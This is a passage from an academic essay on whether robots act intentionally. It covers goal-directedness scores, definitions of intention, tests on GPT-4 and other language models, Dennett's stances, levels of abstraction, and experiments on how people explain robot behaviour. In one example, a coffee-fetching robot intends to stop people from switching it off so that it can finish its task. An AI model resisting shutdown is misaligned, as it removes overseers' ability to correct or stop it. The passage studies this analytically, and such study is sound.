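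The answer is less clear for a robot that plans. Shakey's planner worked from written descriptions of what each action does. Shakey could not have corrected a description to match a changed world, but if an engineer had done so, it would have made a different plan. Similarly, a robot with a trained neural network might carry on as before if its actions started to have different effects, but retraining it in the altered world would give it a different policy. Whether it passes the test depends on whether training counts as part of the system.

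MacDermott and colleagues, who took their inspiration from Kenton and colleagues, raise a related complaint. The procedure needs someone to mark certain variables in the causal model as "mechanisms", but nothing determines which ones. In a simple example of a mouse looking for cheese, the procedure finds an agent when the variables are marked and none when they aren't, although the two models are essentially the same. It also gives only a yes or a no, while MacDermott and colleagues think goal-directedness comes in degrees.

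### A score for the two corridors

*Maximum entropy goal-directedness* measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. It follows Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

In the earlier two-corridor example, suppose the goal is worth +1 if the robot gets through and −1 if it meets a closed door. The calculation has three steps.

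1. Work out how a system with this goal would behave at each level of competence, assuming nothing else about it. For a choice like this one, the probability of taking the open corridor is *p* = e^β / (e^β + e^−β). The number β stands for competence. At β = 0 the system chooses at random, and as β grows it takes the open corridor more and more reliably.
2. Find the β that best predicts what the robot actually does. The measure of success is the average natural logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to the robot's choices. A perfect prediction scores 0, and worse ones score below 0.
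3. Subtract the score of a random guess, which is ln ½, or −0.69.

| How often the robot takes the open corridor | Best-fitting β | Average log-probability | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (it tosses a coin) | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.20 | −0.67 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.69 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 100% | infinite | 0 | 0.69 |

The score measures evidence that the robot has the goal. A score of 0.69 (ln 2) means that each correct choice is twice as probable if the robot has the goal as by chance. Over ten trips, the evidence adds up to 6.9, or odds of 1,024 to 1. A robot that chooses correctly 60% of the time provides hardly any evidence per trip.

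A robot that always takes the east corridor, open or not, scores 0. Its behaviour is regular, but the goal of getting through doesn't help predict it, because the east corridor is open only half the time. A robot that always picks the closed corridor scores 0.69, because its choices are just as unlikely to be an accident as those of a robot that always picks the open one. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a system a negative score instead.

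They also prove that a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect, and that rescaling the goal's values does not change the score. In a small simulated world with a cliff, a perfect policy's score fell as they enlarged the target area. An easy goal can be reached in many ways, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the system was aiming at it.

The score depends heavily on what the investigator chooses to measure. Any system that behaves in a fixed way looks perfectly goal-directed if the supposed goal is to perform exactly the actions it performs. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think scoring a language model against the text it produces would not be very informative. A low score may mean only that nobody thought of the right goal. The measure also requires running different policies in the robot's surroundings, so recordings of the robot are not enough.

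The score also doesn't depend on how the robot makes its choice. A robot that reflexively turns towards the open door gets 0.69, and so does one that plans a route to the ward. In a world without holograms or coloured lenses, Yvain's robot would score well on removing blue things. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their measure describes behaviour only in the circumstances where someone measures it. They suggest that changing the circumstances, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from spurious ones.

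### Intended outcomes and side effects

A robot with a goal does not intend everything it causes. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that separates intended outcomes from side effects. In the definition's simplest form, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome.

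Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get it anyway. But he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

Their robot surgeon operates on a patient who will certainly die without surgery and will probably die with it. Suppose the operation succeeds one time in ten, and the robot values survival at 1 and death at 0. Operating is then worth 0.1 and doing nothing is worth 0. If the patient dies, we can test whether the robot intended the death by supposing that doing nothing was also guaranteed to end in death. Doing nothing would still be worth 0, and the robot would still prefer to operate, so it did not intend the death. Now suppose that any patient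 the operation would save would also survive without it. Doing nothing would then be worth 0.1, the same as operating, and the robot would have no reason to prefer surgery. So when a patient survives, the robot intended that outcome, however unlikely it was.

In another of their examples, a robot fetching coffee must get beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off before the coffee is ready. Under the definition, it intends all three steps, including resisting shutdown, because it could skip any step that was guaranteed to happen anyway. A robot can therefore intend to stop people from switching it off just so that it can finish making coffee, without valuing its own survival.

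People often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Alice gives to charity to help others, to look good and to reduce her tax, but she would keep the money if giving brought only one of these benefits. Guaranteeing her one of them whether or not she gave would not make keeping the money just as good as giving. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes that would make the alternative just as good if they were all guaranteed, and that would no longer do so if any were left out. The set includes all three benefits but not the charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives.

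Ward and colleagues' definition builds on one that Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner gave in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). As Ward and colleagues present the earlier definition, an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it acts to influence the relevant variable, the outcome is possible given what the agent does, and no possible outcome would be better for the agent. Under both definitions, the robot surgeon intends the patient to survive.

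The two definitions give different results when the best outcome is a matter of luck. Ward and colleagues imagine a program that recommends videos and gains from the time people spend watching. It shows a man addictive videos and he keeps watching. The program would gain most if he fell asleep with the app still running, but it cannot make him do that. According to Ward and colleagues, the earlier definition implies that the program intends him to "watch" only when he happens to fall asleep. This is backwards, since the program chose the addictive videos to keep him watching while awake. Their own definition avoids this result because it lets an agent intend only what the agent believes it can influence.

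Whether a machine has beliefs is part of the dispute, and any beliefs it has are hard to inspect. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which an investigator guarantees the outcome and observes whether the system changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the system departs from its alternative policy only when it gains by doing so, and if it would make the best possible choice after any change to its world, which no real robot can do.

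Researchers applied a behavioural test of intention to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters put it directly in front of the trained program, the program still ran to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places changed course to get the coin. With the coin at the right-hand end, both programs would have appeared to be trying to get it.

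Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the text as instructions for C-4 until the user named it, or that the name may have led it to prioritise being harmless over being helpful. On either explanation, naming C-4 affected GPT-4's response,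 so the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make the explosive.

The GPT-4 tests also depart from the formal definition, which requires a change of policy. In the tests, the same network received a different prompt and gave a different answer. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far the idea of a policy applies to language models, and they count any difference in meaning between two answers as a change of policy. That may be reasonable in practice, but a thermostat would pass a test of that kind. If the sun keeps the room warm, the thermostat leaves the heating off, which would count as evidence that it had intended to warm the room.

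### Measurements on language models

Language models now do the planning in some robots, so measurements on them bear on robots too. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to separate how able a model is from how fully it uses its abilities. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of the model's abilities − random result).

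In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement contained a random error. Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing it separately on parts of the task, such as finding the height of a single block. If random choices give a tower of 15 cm on average, and a model that measures well enough to reach 17 cm actually reaches 16 cm, it scores 0.5 because it has achieved half of the improvement it was capable of. A model with weaker abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

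They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, even when the task involved no more than five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking more. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score.

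Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. The more lasting result is that the models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, and in a separate test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. This suggests that the scores reflect a fairly stable trait. But Everitt and colleagues tested only how fully a model pursued the goal in its prompt. If training had also taught a model to keep its answers short, it may have stopped measuring because it was pursuing that goal instead.

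Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked inside a model as well. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, small mazes as text and had it find its way to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a maze did not significantly change its performance. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time.

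The researchers then took away the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model had learned from games that keys mean progress. An observer who saw only the mazes with doors would have had no reason to think so.

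Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to read the contents of each maze square from the model's internal activity. Before the model began to reason about its move, this decoded map was right for about 75% of squares. It placed the goal less than two steps from its true position on average, even in the largest mazes. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been correct on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the failures came from an inaccurate representation of the maze rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

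That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the figure suggests. The model has only four possible moves, and more than one is often correct, so some of the agreement must be due to chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real maze slightly better than the decoded map (about 87% against 82.5%). Arghal and colleagues attribute this to having picked a single location for a goal that appears on the map as a smear. Allowing several candidate locations raised the agreement, but it would also make almost any move more likely to count as correct.

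Castelfranchi's distinction requires that a representation of the goal both exist and guide behaviour. Arghal and colleagues did a preliminary test of this by altering the model's internal activity as if the goal or the model's own position were somewhere else. Altering one layer of the network at the places where they had read the map had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they altered all the layers at once, and then only at certain points in the text. So the researchers can read the map, but it is still uncertain whether the model uses it in the form they read.

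### What a high score leaves undecided

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. Much of their case concerns how specifically one describes a goal. If a mouse runs to the cheese, its goal may be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Similarly, a robot that always takes the open corridor gets the same score of 0.69 whether the supposed goal is to reach the ward or to avoid closed doors.

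An experimenter can tell those two goals apart by opening a corridor that leads away from the ward. But each experiment rules out only the alternative goals that someone has thought of. People could easily suspect that a key was distracting a language model because they have played the same games, but a distraction that means nothing to people would be much harder to guess.

Rajcic and Søgaard also discuss a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives every mouse in that maze a score of 0, so the score doesn't show that this mouse isn't looking for cheese. The same applies to the robot searching for the missing packet. The calculations soon become unmanageable with several agents, because what one mouse should do depends on what it expects the others to do.

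They are just as sceptical about looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another network to identify the task from the connection strengths. It did no better than chance. They conclude that different goals don't produce distinctive internal patterns, because a system can pursue the same goal through many different internal arrangements. The experiment is too small to support such a general conclusion, and as they admit, the second network may have failed to detect a difference that was there. Arghal and colleagues did find traces of a goal's location in a model's activity while it worked on the task.

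Rajcic and Søgaard's main claim is also less drastic than it sounds. The investigator chooses the goal and the circumstances, but once those are fixed, it is a fact about the robots that one scores 0.69 and another scores 0. They say they could accept such measures as practical tools, provided that people state the assumptions behind them.

Better experiments might one day show that a robot contains a representation of the ward, and that changing the ward's location in this representation changes where the robot goes. The robot would then have a goal in Castelfranchi's sense, at least in terms of its causal role. But this would not show that the representation is about the ward for the robot itself, as the strict sense requires, because changing a thermostat's setting also changes the heating without the setting being about anything for the thermostat.

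## Ascribing intentions at a chosen level of abstraction

In the ascriptive version of the loose sense, a robot acts intentionally if an observer has to explain its behaviour by intentions, and nobody has to find a goal inside it. The answer therefore depends on the observer as well as the robot, particularly on what she can see and which other explanations are available to her.

### Three ways to predict a robot

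The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do, which he calls *stances*. Someone who takes the *physical stance* works from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores the physics and assumes the thing will work as designed. People do this when they trust an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

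In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett describes the steps by which such treatment yields a prediction. Suppose a nurse sees the hospital robot stop in front of the bed that blocks the east corridor. To predict its next move, she

1. decides to treat the robot as a rational agent;
2. works out what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it can sense (the east corridor is blocked, and the west corridor was open this morning);
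3. works out what it ought to want, given what it is for (to get the medicine to room 12);
4. predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true, so it will turn round and take the west corridor.

She can do this in a second without having seen the robot's code. The engineer could make the same prediction from the design stance by following the replanning routine. A physicist could in principle make it from the voltages in the circuits, though the calculation would probably take longer than the robot's trip. The nurse's shortcut fails when the robot doesn't behave rationally. If it keeps driving into the bed, she has to explain this from the design stance (the avoidance software has crashed) or the physical stance (a sock is covering the sensor).

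The intentional stance can easily be applied to anything. Dennett gives the example of a lectern, which could be described as a rational agent that wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but we can predict that without it. The stance is more useful for a chess program, because an opponent can predict the program's moves far better by working out which move would be best than by studying the code.

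Dennett holds that if the intentional stance reliably predicts a wide range of a system's behaviour, the system is a believer, and there is no further fact about whether it really believes anything. Anyone who accepts this will see much less difference between the loose and strict senses. But Dennett sets a higher standard for blame. As Sullins reports, he holds that a culpable machine would need beliefs about its beliefs and desires about its desires, which he didn't think any machine of the time had.

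### Fixing what the observer can see

Sullins's levels of abstraction belong to a method that requires people to state what they are observing before they argue about what it is. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, start with the *observable*, a variable with a fixed set of possible values and a statement of the feature it stands for. For a traffic light in Rome, colour might be an observable with the values red, amber and green. In Oxford it would need a fourth value, because red and amber also light up together.

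A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. Floridi and Sanders (2004) also call this set an *interface* in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. Lower levels include more detail than higher ones.

A system can seem to behave differently depending on which details an observer leaves out. Floridi and Sanders imagine watching a game of chess in which the observer can see each piece's column but not its row. A rook that moves along its column seems to stay put, a rook and a bishop look alike, and captures seem to happen at random, though nothing in the game is random. An observer who adds a second view showing only the rows can recover every move.

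An analyst who uses several levels must also keep them consistent. Suppose one description of the hospital robot records only whether it is moving or stopped, and a more detailed one records its wheel speed. If the first rules out moving while the door ahead is closed, the second must not allow a wheel speed of half a metre a second while the door is closed. In symbols, let R be the relation between higher-level readings *a* and lower-level readings *c*. Then *c* is allowed only if R(*a*, *c*) holds for some allowed *a*.

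To describe things that change, Floridi and Sanders treat them as *transition systems*, which consist of a set of states and rules for moving from one state to another. At a given level, they count a transition system as an agent if it has

- *interactivity*: it responds to a stimulus by changing state;
- *autonomy*: it can change state without a stimulus;
- *adaptability*: it can change the rules by which it changes state.

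(Autonomy here is not engineering autonomy. A remote-controlled robot with a ticking clock inside it changes state without a stimulus.)

Even a stone can gain or lose one of these properties. Someone watching it from ten metres away for ten seconds sees no interaction, but over a whole day it absorbs sunlight and gives off heat at night.

Whether a system counts as adaptable depends especially on the level of abstraction chosen. In the early 1960s Donald Michie described a machine made of matchboxes that learns noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position, and the coloured beads inside it stand for possible moves. To make the machine's move, an operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position. After each game, the operator adds beads for the moves that led to a win or a draw and removes beads for the moves that led to a loss.

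In *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, a 2014 chapter, Floridi describes this machine at three levels. Someone who watches a single game cannot see that the machine learns. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees it improve, so its rule for choosing moves seems to change, and at this level it is an agent. But someone who can also look inside the boxes finds that the machine has always followed the same rule, which is to draw a bead from the box for the current position. Only the beads have changed, and they are part of the machine's state. At this level the machine is not adaptable, so it is not an agent.

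### Good and evil without a mind

Neither the three criteria nor the accompanying definition of good and evil mentions a mind. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders define a threshold on the observables. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it.

When the observables are numbers, the threshold can be a formula with a tolerance. For the hospital robot, the formula might be the number of minutes by which a dose arrives late, with a tolerance of fifteen. A robot whose doses are always fourteen minutes late then counts as good, while one that is punctual for a year and then delivers a single dose sixteen minutes late counts as evil. Floridi and Sanders separate an agent's morality from its responsibility, so they do not intend these labels as judgments of character, although the labels would be absurd if read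 that way. A more lenient formula, such as the percentage of late doses, would also help, and Floridi suggests something similar for a program that filters email. In any case, people have to choose the formula and the tolerance, so the method still relies on their moral judgment to determine what counts as harm, even though it makes no reference to the agent's mental states.

Floridi's chapter also contains a thought experiment about two carers, H and W, whom we can see only through a security camera. Both respond to the patient, make changes without prompting and revise their procedures based on past results. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human and the other is a machine, and Floridi challenges the reader to tell which is which. He concludes that if we can't, we should count both as moral agents.

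This conclusion depends heavily on what the camera records. The thought experiment shows that H and W are alike in the respects that the chosen level of abstraction includes, but anyone who thinks intention matters will object that this level leaves it out. Floridi replies that we have no guaranteed access even to other people's mental states, so the analysis should rest on what we can observe. He thinks intentions become relevant later, when we want to know whether the agent is responsible for what it did.

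### Sullins's test for intention

Sullins keeps the levels of abstraction but brings intention back in. He counts a robot's behaviour as intentional if it is "complex enough that one is forced to rely on standard folk psychological notions" of a predisposition or intention to do good or harm. To conclude that the machine is a moral agent, he also requires that its programming and environment together cause it to act harmfully or beneficially, and that its actions be "seemingly deliberate and calculated".

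The word "seemingly" means that the robot needs only to appear to deliberate. Sullins says the same about the beliefs he requires for responsibility, which may be merely apparent as long as they motivate what the machine does.

It is less clear who must be "forced" to ascribe an intention. In his abstract, Sullins says that an observer must be able to analyse or explain the behaviour *only* by ascribing an intention. This test makes sense only if it is applied at a particular level of abstraction, using what an observer can see at that level. Otherwise no programmed robot would ever pass, because its program always provides another explanation.

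### The hospital robot at three levels

Suppose the hospital robot takes painkillers round the ward every afternoon. It visits first whichever patient has pressed the call button most often in the past hour. For each hour of the day it also stores an average travel time for each corridor, and it takes the corridor with the lower average. After each trip it updates the average for the corridor it used:

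new average = 0.8 × old average + 0.2 × latest time.

At three o'clock the average trip time is 40 seconds for the east corridor and 60 for the west. The hospital then changes its visiting hours, and crowds slow the trip through the east corridor to 120 seconds. After the first slow trip, the east average rises to 56, so the robot takes the east corridor again the next day. After the second, the average rises to 68.8, and the robot uses the west corridor from the third day.

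| Level | What the observer can see | Interactive? | Autonomous? | Adaptable? | Does she need to ascribe an intention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | The robot's movements, its load, the visitors, the patients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Plausibly |
| Control program | The code and all the stored numbers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Circuits | Voltages and currents | Yes | Yes | No | The question doesn't arise |

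A nurse on the ward sees the robot stop for people, start its round without prompting, and change its route after two bad afternoons. It is an agent by Floridi and Sanders's criteria. She may well say that it is avoiding the crowds to reach the patients in the worst pain. That is an intention to do good, and the behaviour looks deliberate, so the robot arguably passes Sullins's test as well.

The engineer who reads the program sees two rules that have never changed, one for choosing a corridor and one for ordering the patients. Only the stored numbers have changed. At her level of abstraction, the robot is not adaptable, and she doesn't need to mention what it wants. Someone who measures voltages can't ask what the robot wants, because the observables at that level don't include patients, painkillers or corridors.

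The nurse thinks the robot is avoiding crowds, so when the hospital goes back to its old visiting hours, she should expect it to return to the east corridor, which is now clear. But it will stay in the west corridor unless that route starts taking longer than 68.8 seconds, because it no longer makes the trips that would lower the east corridor's average. The engineer can predict this from the stored numbers. The nurse can keep her explanation by adding that the robot doesn't know the crowds have gone, which is good folk psychology, but she would probably think of that only after the robot had surprised her.

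### Who chooses the level

If the same robot is an agent on the ward but not in the engineer's office, its status depends on who chooses the level of abstraction. Sullins requires only that the level be "reasonable", though he points to the level at which the agents interact. For a patient and a robot that brings painkillers, this is the ward. He also says that a robot is a more robust moral agent if it seems autonomous from many points of view, which would make its status depend less on any single choice of level.

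Floridi and Sanders think people can rank levels of abstraction by how well they cohere with other levels, how fully they use the same data, and how well they meet the needs of explanation and prediction. The program level does well on the use of data, since it explains why the robot keeps taking the west corridor. The ward level does better for a nurse who has two seconds to decide whether to step aside. Some levels are therefore better than others for a given purpose, but people who disagree about whether the robot acts intentionally at all will probably also disagree about which level is best for deciding that question.

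The definition of an observable also lets someone decide the question by stipulation. Floridi and Sanders allow observables that nobody can measure or perceive and that exist only in a conceptual model. Someone could therefore add the observable "wants to help the patient", with the values yes and no, and choose yes without observing the robot's behaviour. Such a level of abstraction would do worse in their ranking if it predicted nothing new, and Dennett would object to ascribing beliefs to the lectern for the same reason.

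Floridi (2013), in *The Ethics of Information*, responds to the related charge that human convention determines whether a process counts as a moral action. He describes an accident in October 2007, when a computerised anti-aircraft gun went out of control during a South African army exercise and killed nine soldiers. The army first suspected a software fault, but the eventual verdict was a mechanical problem combined with human negligence. Floridi doubts that this was a question of interpretation.

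He is right that the investigators could not choose what had caused the deaths. But they found the cause by examining the gun in more detail than anyone watching the exercise could have, and once they had, nobody needed to suppose that the gun had meant to kill. The example is good evidence that there are facts at each level of abstraction, but it gives little support to the level at which machines look like agents.

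Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, use Floridi and Sanders's method to argue against them. They contrast the user's view of a machine with the designer's, and consider machines controlled by a table that is unmodifiable, modifiable or fully modifiable. To a user, a machine with an unmodifiable table may look much like a person, but the designer can see the table, which they think is enough to distinguish the machine from a human agent. They conclude that this machine is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. They hold that the designer keeps a strong moral responsibility even if a machine can fully modify its table, and learns and has intentionality in a way that meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions.

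The best reply is that human agency also disappears at a low enough level of abstraction. Sullins, restating Floridi and Sanders's point, says that an observer at such a level would see only the mechanical operations of our bodies. If a neuroscientist wrote out the rules by which a nurse's brain works, few people would conclude that the nurse had never intended anything. So the designer's ability to see the robot's rules does not by itself prove that the robot has no intentions.

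Grodzinsky and colleagues can answer that somebody wrote the robot's table but nobody wrote the nurse's. That difference matters a great deal for who is responsible. It bears on intention only if a being cannot have intentions that someone else designed into it, and that claim needs its own argument.

In *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, Richard Lucas (2012) of the University of Canberra argues that there are no natural levels of abstraction. He finds difficulties in how Floridi and Sanders use interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, and considers their examples particularly problematic. He concludes that the level at which they identify moral agents is "too artificial and too simple" to be a natural characterisation of morality.

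The charge of artificiality has some force, because Floridi, in *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, calls some levels of abstraction natural, including those at which software that learns a user's voice is an agent. But the method doesn't need that claim. Floridi and Sanders describe modelling as design rather than discovery, and they compare Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence to a driving test. Societies decide who is a good driver by setting a test rather than by listing reaction times and eyesight scores, and nobody objects that the test is artificial as long as it keeps bad drivers off the road.

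The charge of simplicity is harder to answer, and one of Floridi and Sanders's own examples supports it. They say that a swinging pendulum appears autonomous if the level leaves out gravity and air resistance. It becomes adaptive once the level includes air resistance, and interactive when the observer also hears it whistle. If the pendulum keeps each property as the next is added, as the example seems to imply, it meets all three conditions and is an agent. Floridi and Sanders could accept that, since they treat everything as relative to a level, or say that the level is a poor one. But a test of agency that a pendulum can pass will not convince anyone who doubts that the hospital robot is an agent.

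### Whether "forced" only measures ignorance

Floridi and Sanders conclude that software that learns is an agent at the level of abstraction of a customer who has no access to the code, but not at that of someone who can read it. If the hospital robot's manufacturer published its software, the robot could stop being an agent for its users without any change in its behaviour.

Sullins's test has the same weakness. The nurse has to ascribe an intention to the robot because she doesn't know its rule about call buttons. Once the engineer explains the rule, she can say "it goes to whoever pressed most often" without mentioning concern for people in pain, even though the robot's behavior hasn't changed. The test seems to measure how little she knew about how the robot works.

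If a robot runs on learned neural networks, the engineer may not be able to explain much of its behavior. She can inspect every number in the network and still be unable to reduce them to a short rule about call buttons, so she will often have to predict the robot as the nurse does, from what it seems to be trying to do. The need for folk psychology then depends less on who has access to the code, but it could still come from ignorance that the nurse and the engineer share.

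Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything on Earth from physics alone. They watch a stockbroker order some shares and predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone and every vibration of his vocal cords. But countless other movements, even by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Dennett argues that Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern, even though they know every physical fact.

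The hospital robot's behaviour has a pattern of this kind too. The medicine will reach room 12 whether the robot goes east or west, stops for one visitor or five, or has to turn back for a bed. Someone who traced only the instructions the program carried out would miss this. So on a more generous reading of Sullins, an observer is forced to ascribe an intention if she would otherwise miss such a pattern, however much else she knows.

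This reading makes the test depend more on the robot and less on the observer. It also brings the engineer's description of the robot closer to the nurse's. The engineer can tell from the planning program that the robot would find another route, but to say so she has to mention what the route is for. She still doesn't have to say that the robot means well. The pattern in its deliveries supports the claim that it is aiming at room 12, but Sullins's test requires considerably more, an intention to do good or harm.

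### A puppet and a laundry cart

The ascriptive version depends on how behaviour looks and the operational version on how the robot produces it, so a machine can satisfy either one without the other. Suppose the hospital robot has no planning software, and a technician steers it remotely by watching its camera. It swerves round visitors, apologises to them through a loudspeaker, and goes first to the patient who looks worst. Everyone on the ward explains this behaviour by intentions and would struggle to explain it any other way. The Turk, an eighteenth-century chess-playing automaton, impressed audiences by the same means, with a human player hidden inside its cabinet. Researchers who study how people explain robot behaviour also use hidden operators.

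The puppet satisfies the ascriptive version, perhaps more easily than any robot that runs on its own software. It does not satisfy the operational version, because it has no planning or reflexes of its own. The people on the ward are partly right, since there is an intention in the strict sense behind the swerve, but they attribute it to the robot when it belongs to the technician.

Sullins would not count the puppet as a moral agent, but he would exclude it for lack of autonomy, as he does telerobots, before considering intention. He also says that when a machine works with other machines or software, we should raise the level of abstraction to the group and ask the same questions about it. If we extend this to the technician and the robot, the pair is autonomous and acts intentionally. That seems right, but we learn nothing from this about the robot itself.

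The target-seeking torpedo that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow described is the opposite case. It reaches its target by correcting its error, and an engineer can explain its whole course without attributing desires to it. But it does not plan, so it does not fully meet the operational version either. A slightly more elaborate machine would meet it, such as a hospital laundry cart with a map of five infrared beacons. The cart would work out the shortest sequence of beacons to the laundry room, steer towards each in turn by turning to the side with the stronger signal, and back away from anything that touches its bumper.

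The cart behaves intentionally in the operational sense, because its planning and reflexes work together to reach a goal that someone set in advance. Yet a porter who has heard the description in the last paragraph can predict almost everything the cart will do without ascribing beliefs or desires to it. He may still say that the cart "wants" to get to the laundry, as people say that water wants to run downhill.

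The two versions can give different results within a single delivery. Suppose the hospital robot normally runs on its own software, but the technician takes over whenever it gets stuck. It drives down the east corridor by itself, the technician steers it past the bed, and it continues by itself to room 12. On the operational version, the robot stops behaving intentionally at the bed and starts again on the other side. On the ascriptive version, it behaves intentionally throughout, because a patient watching from her doorway sees a robot trying to get past a bed.

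## Experiments on how people explain robot behaviour

A patient who sees a hospital robot inch past a bed may say that it is trying to get through. Psychologists and philosophers have run many experiments on whether people explain robots' behaviour this way. They often show participants pictures of a robot doing something, or tell a story about it, and ask how well a description such as "it wanted the cup" fits.

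People can agree with such a description for different reasons. The patient may find it useful, since someone who thinks the robot is trying to get through will expect it to try again. She may literally believe that the robot wants something. On a questionnaire, she may also choose the description only because it is one of the options, though she would never have put it that way herself. The ascriptive version of the loose sense depends on the description being useful, but researchers can't tell from her rating alone which reason she had.

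### Mechanical or mental descriptions

For *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019), Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues showed 106 Italian speakers 34 picture stories about iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. Each story had three photographs, in which iCub grasped something, pointed, looked at something or moved its head. Below the photographs was a slider between two sentences, one explaining the behaviour mechanically, for instance by calibration or a malfunction, and the other by a mental state such as curiosity. The researchers converted the slider's position into a score from 0 (completely mechanical) to 100 (completely mental).

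The average was 40.73, a little towards the mechanical end. Marchesi and colleagues stress that this differs significantly from 0, but that is a weak test, because the average would have been near 0 only if people had rejected nearly every mental sentence outright. The differences between stories are more informative. One story averaged 78 and another 10, although the robot was the same in both.

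Nine of the stories averaged above 50, and in eight of those iCub was with one other person. The published averages give a mean of 54 for the eleven stories with one person and 35 for the 21 with nobody else (apart from a pointing arm in one). Marchesi and colleagues report no difference between social and solitary stories, but they tested whether people's answers to the social stories rose and fell together, not whether the averages differed. The two stories with two people averaged 29, so the higher scores may be due to what happened in particular stories rather than to the presence of another person.

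People also differed from one another. Among the 89 participants who had no experience with robots, 27 (30.3%) averaged above 50 and 62 averaged below. Their individual answers clustered towards the two ends of the scale. The 17 participants who knew something about robots averaged 36.69, compared with 41.50 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Participants in this experiment could not write their own explanations, so a high score may mean only that "calibration" seemed a poor explanation for iCub turning its head towards someone. Marchesi and colleagues had first asked 14 philosophy graduates to rate the sentences, without the pictures, from 0 (totally mechanical) to 10 (totally mental). The sentences meant to be mechanical averaged 4.3, close to the middle of the scale, so the researchers rewrote 15 of the pairs. They also tried a version with a human actor,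 but participants found the task very strange, so there is no human score to compare with iCub's 40.73.

Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, developed a task in the same format and found in two studies that it had a reliable structure. Reliability means roughly that people answer consistently, and they could do that for any of the three reasons. Galvez and Hanono (2024) searched 501 papers for good questionnaires on whether people attribute mental states to humanoid robots. They kept 11 and concluded that the field still has no standard instrument.

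### The same action by a person and a robot

Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, had 90 university students in Sweden rate the behaviour of either a human or a humanoid robot on the same scale, so that the two could be compared. All the students saw pictures of a character called Ellis in a kitchen, with captions such as "Ellis mops the floor" and "Ellis burns the cake". Ellis was a woman for 47 students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. Four of the eight behaviours were desirable and four were undesirable.

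| What the students rated, from 1 to 7 | Person | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| How intentional the behaviour was (all eight) | 4.14 | 4.16 |
| How intentional it was (the four desirable ones) | 5.40 | 5.00 |
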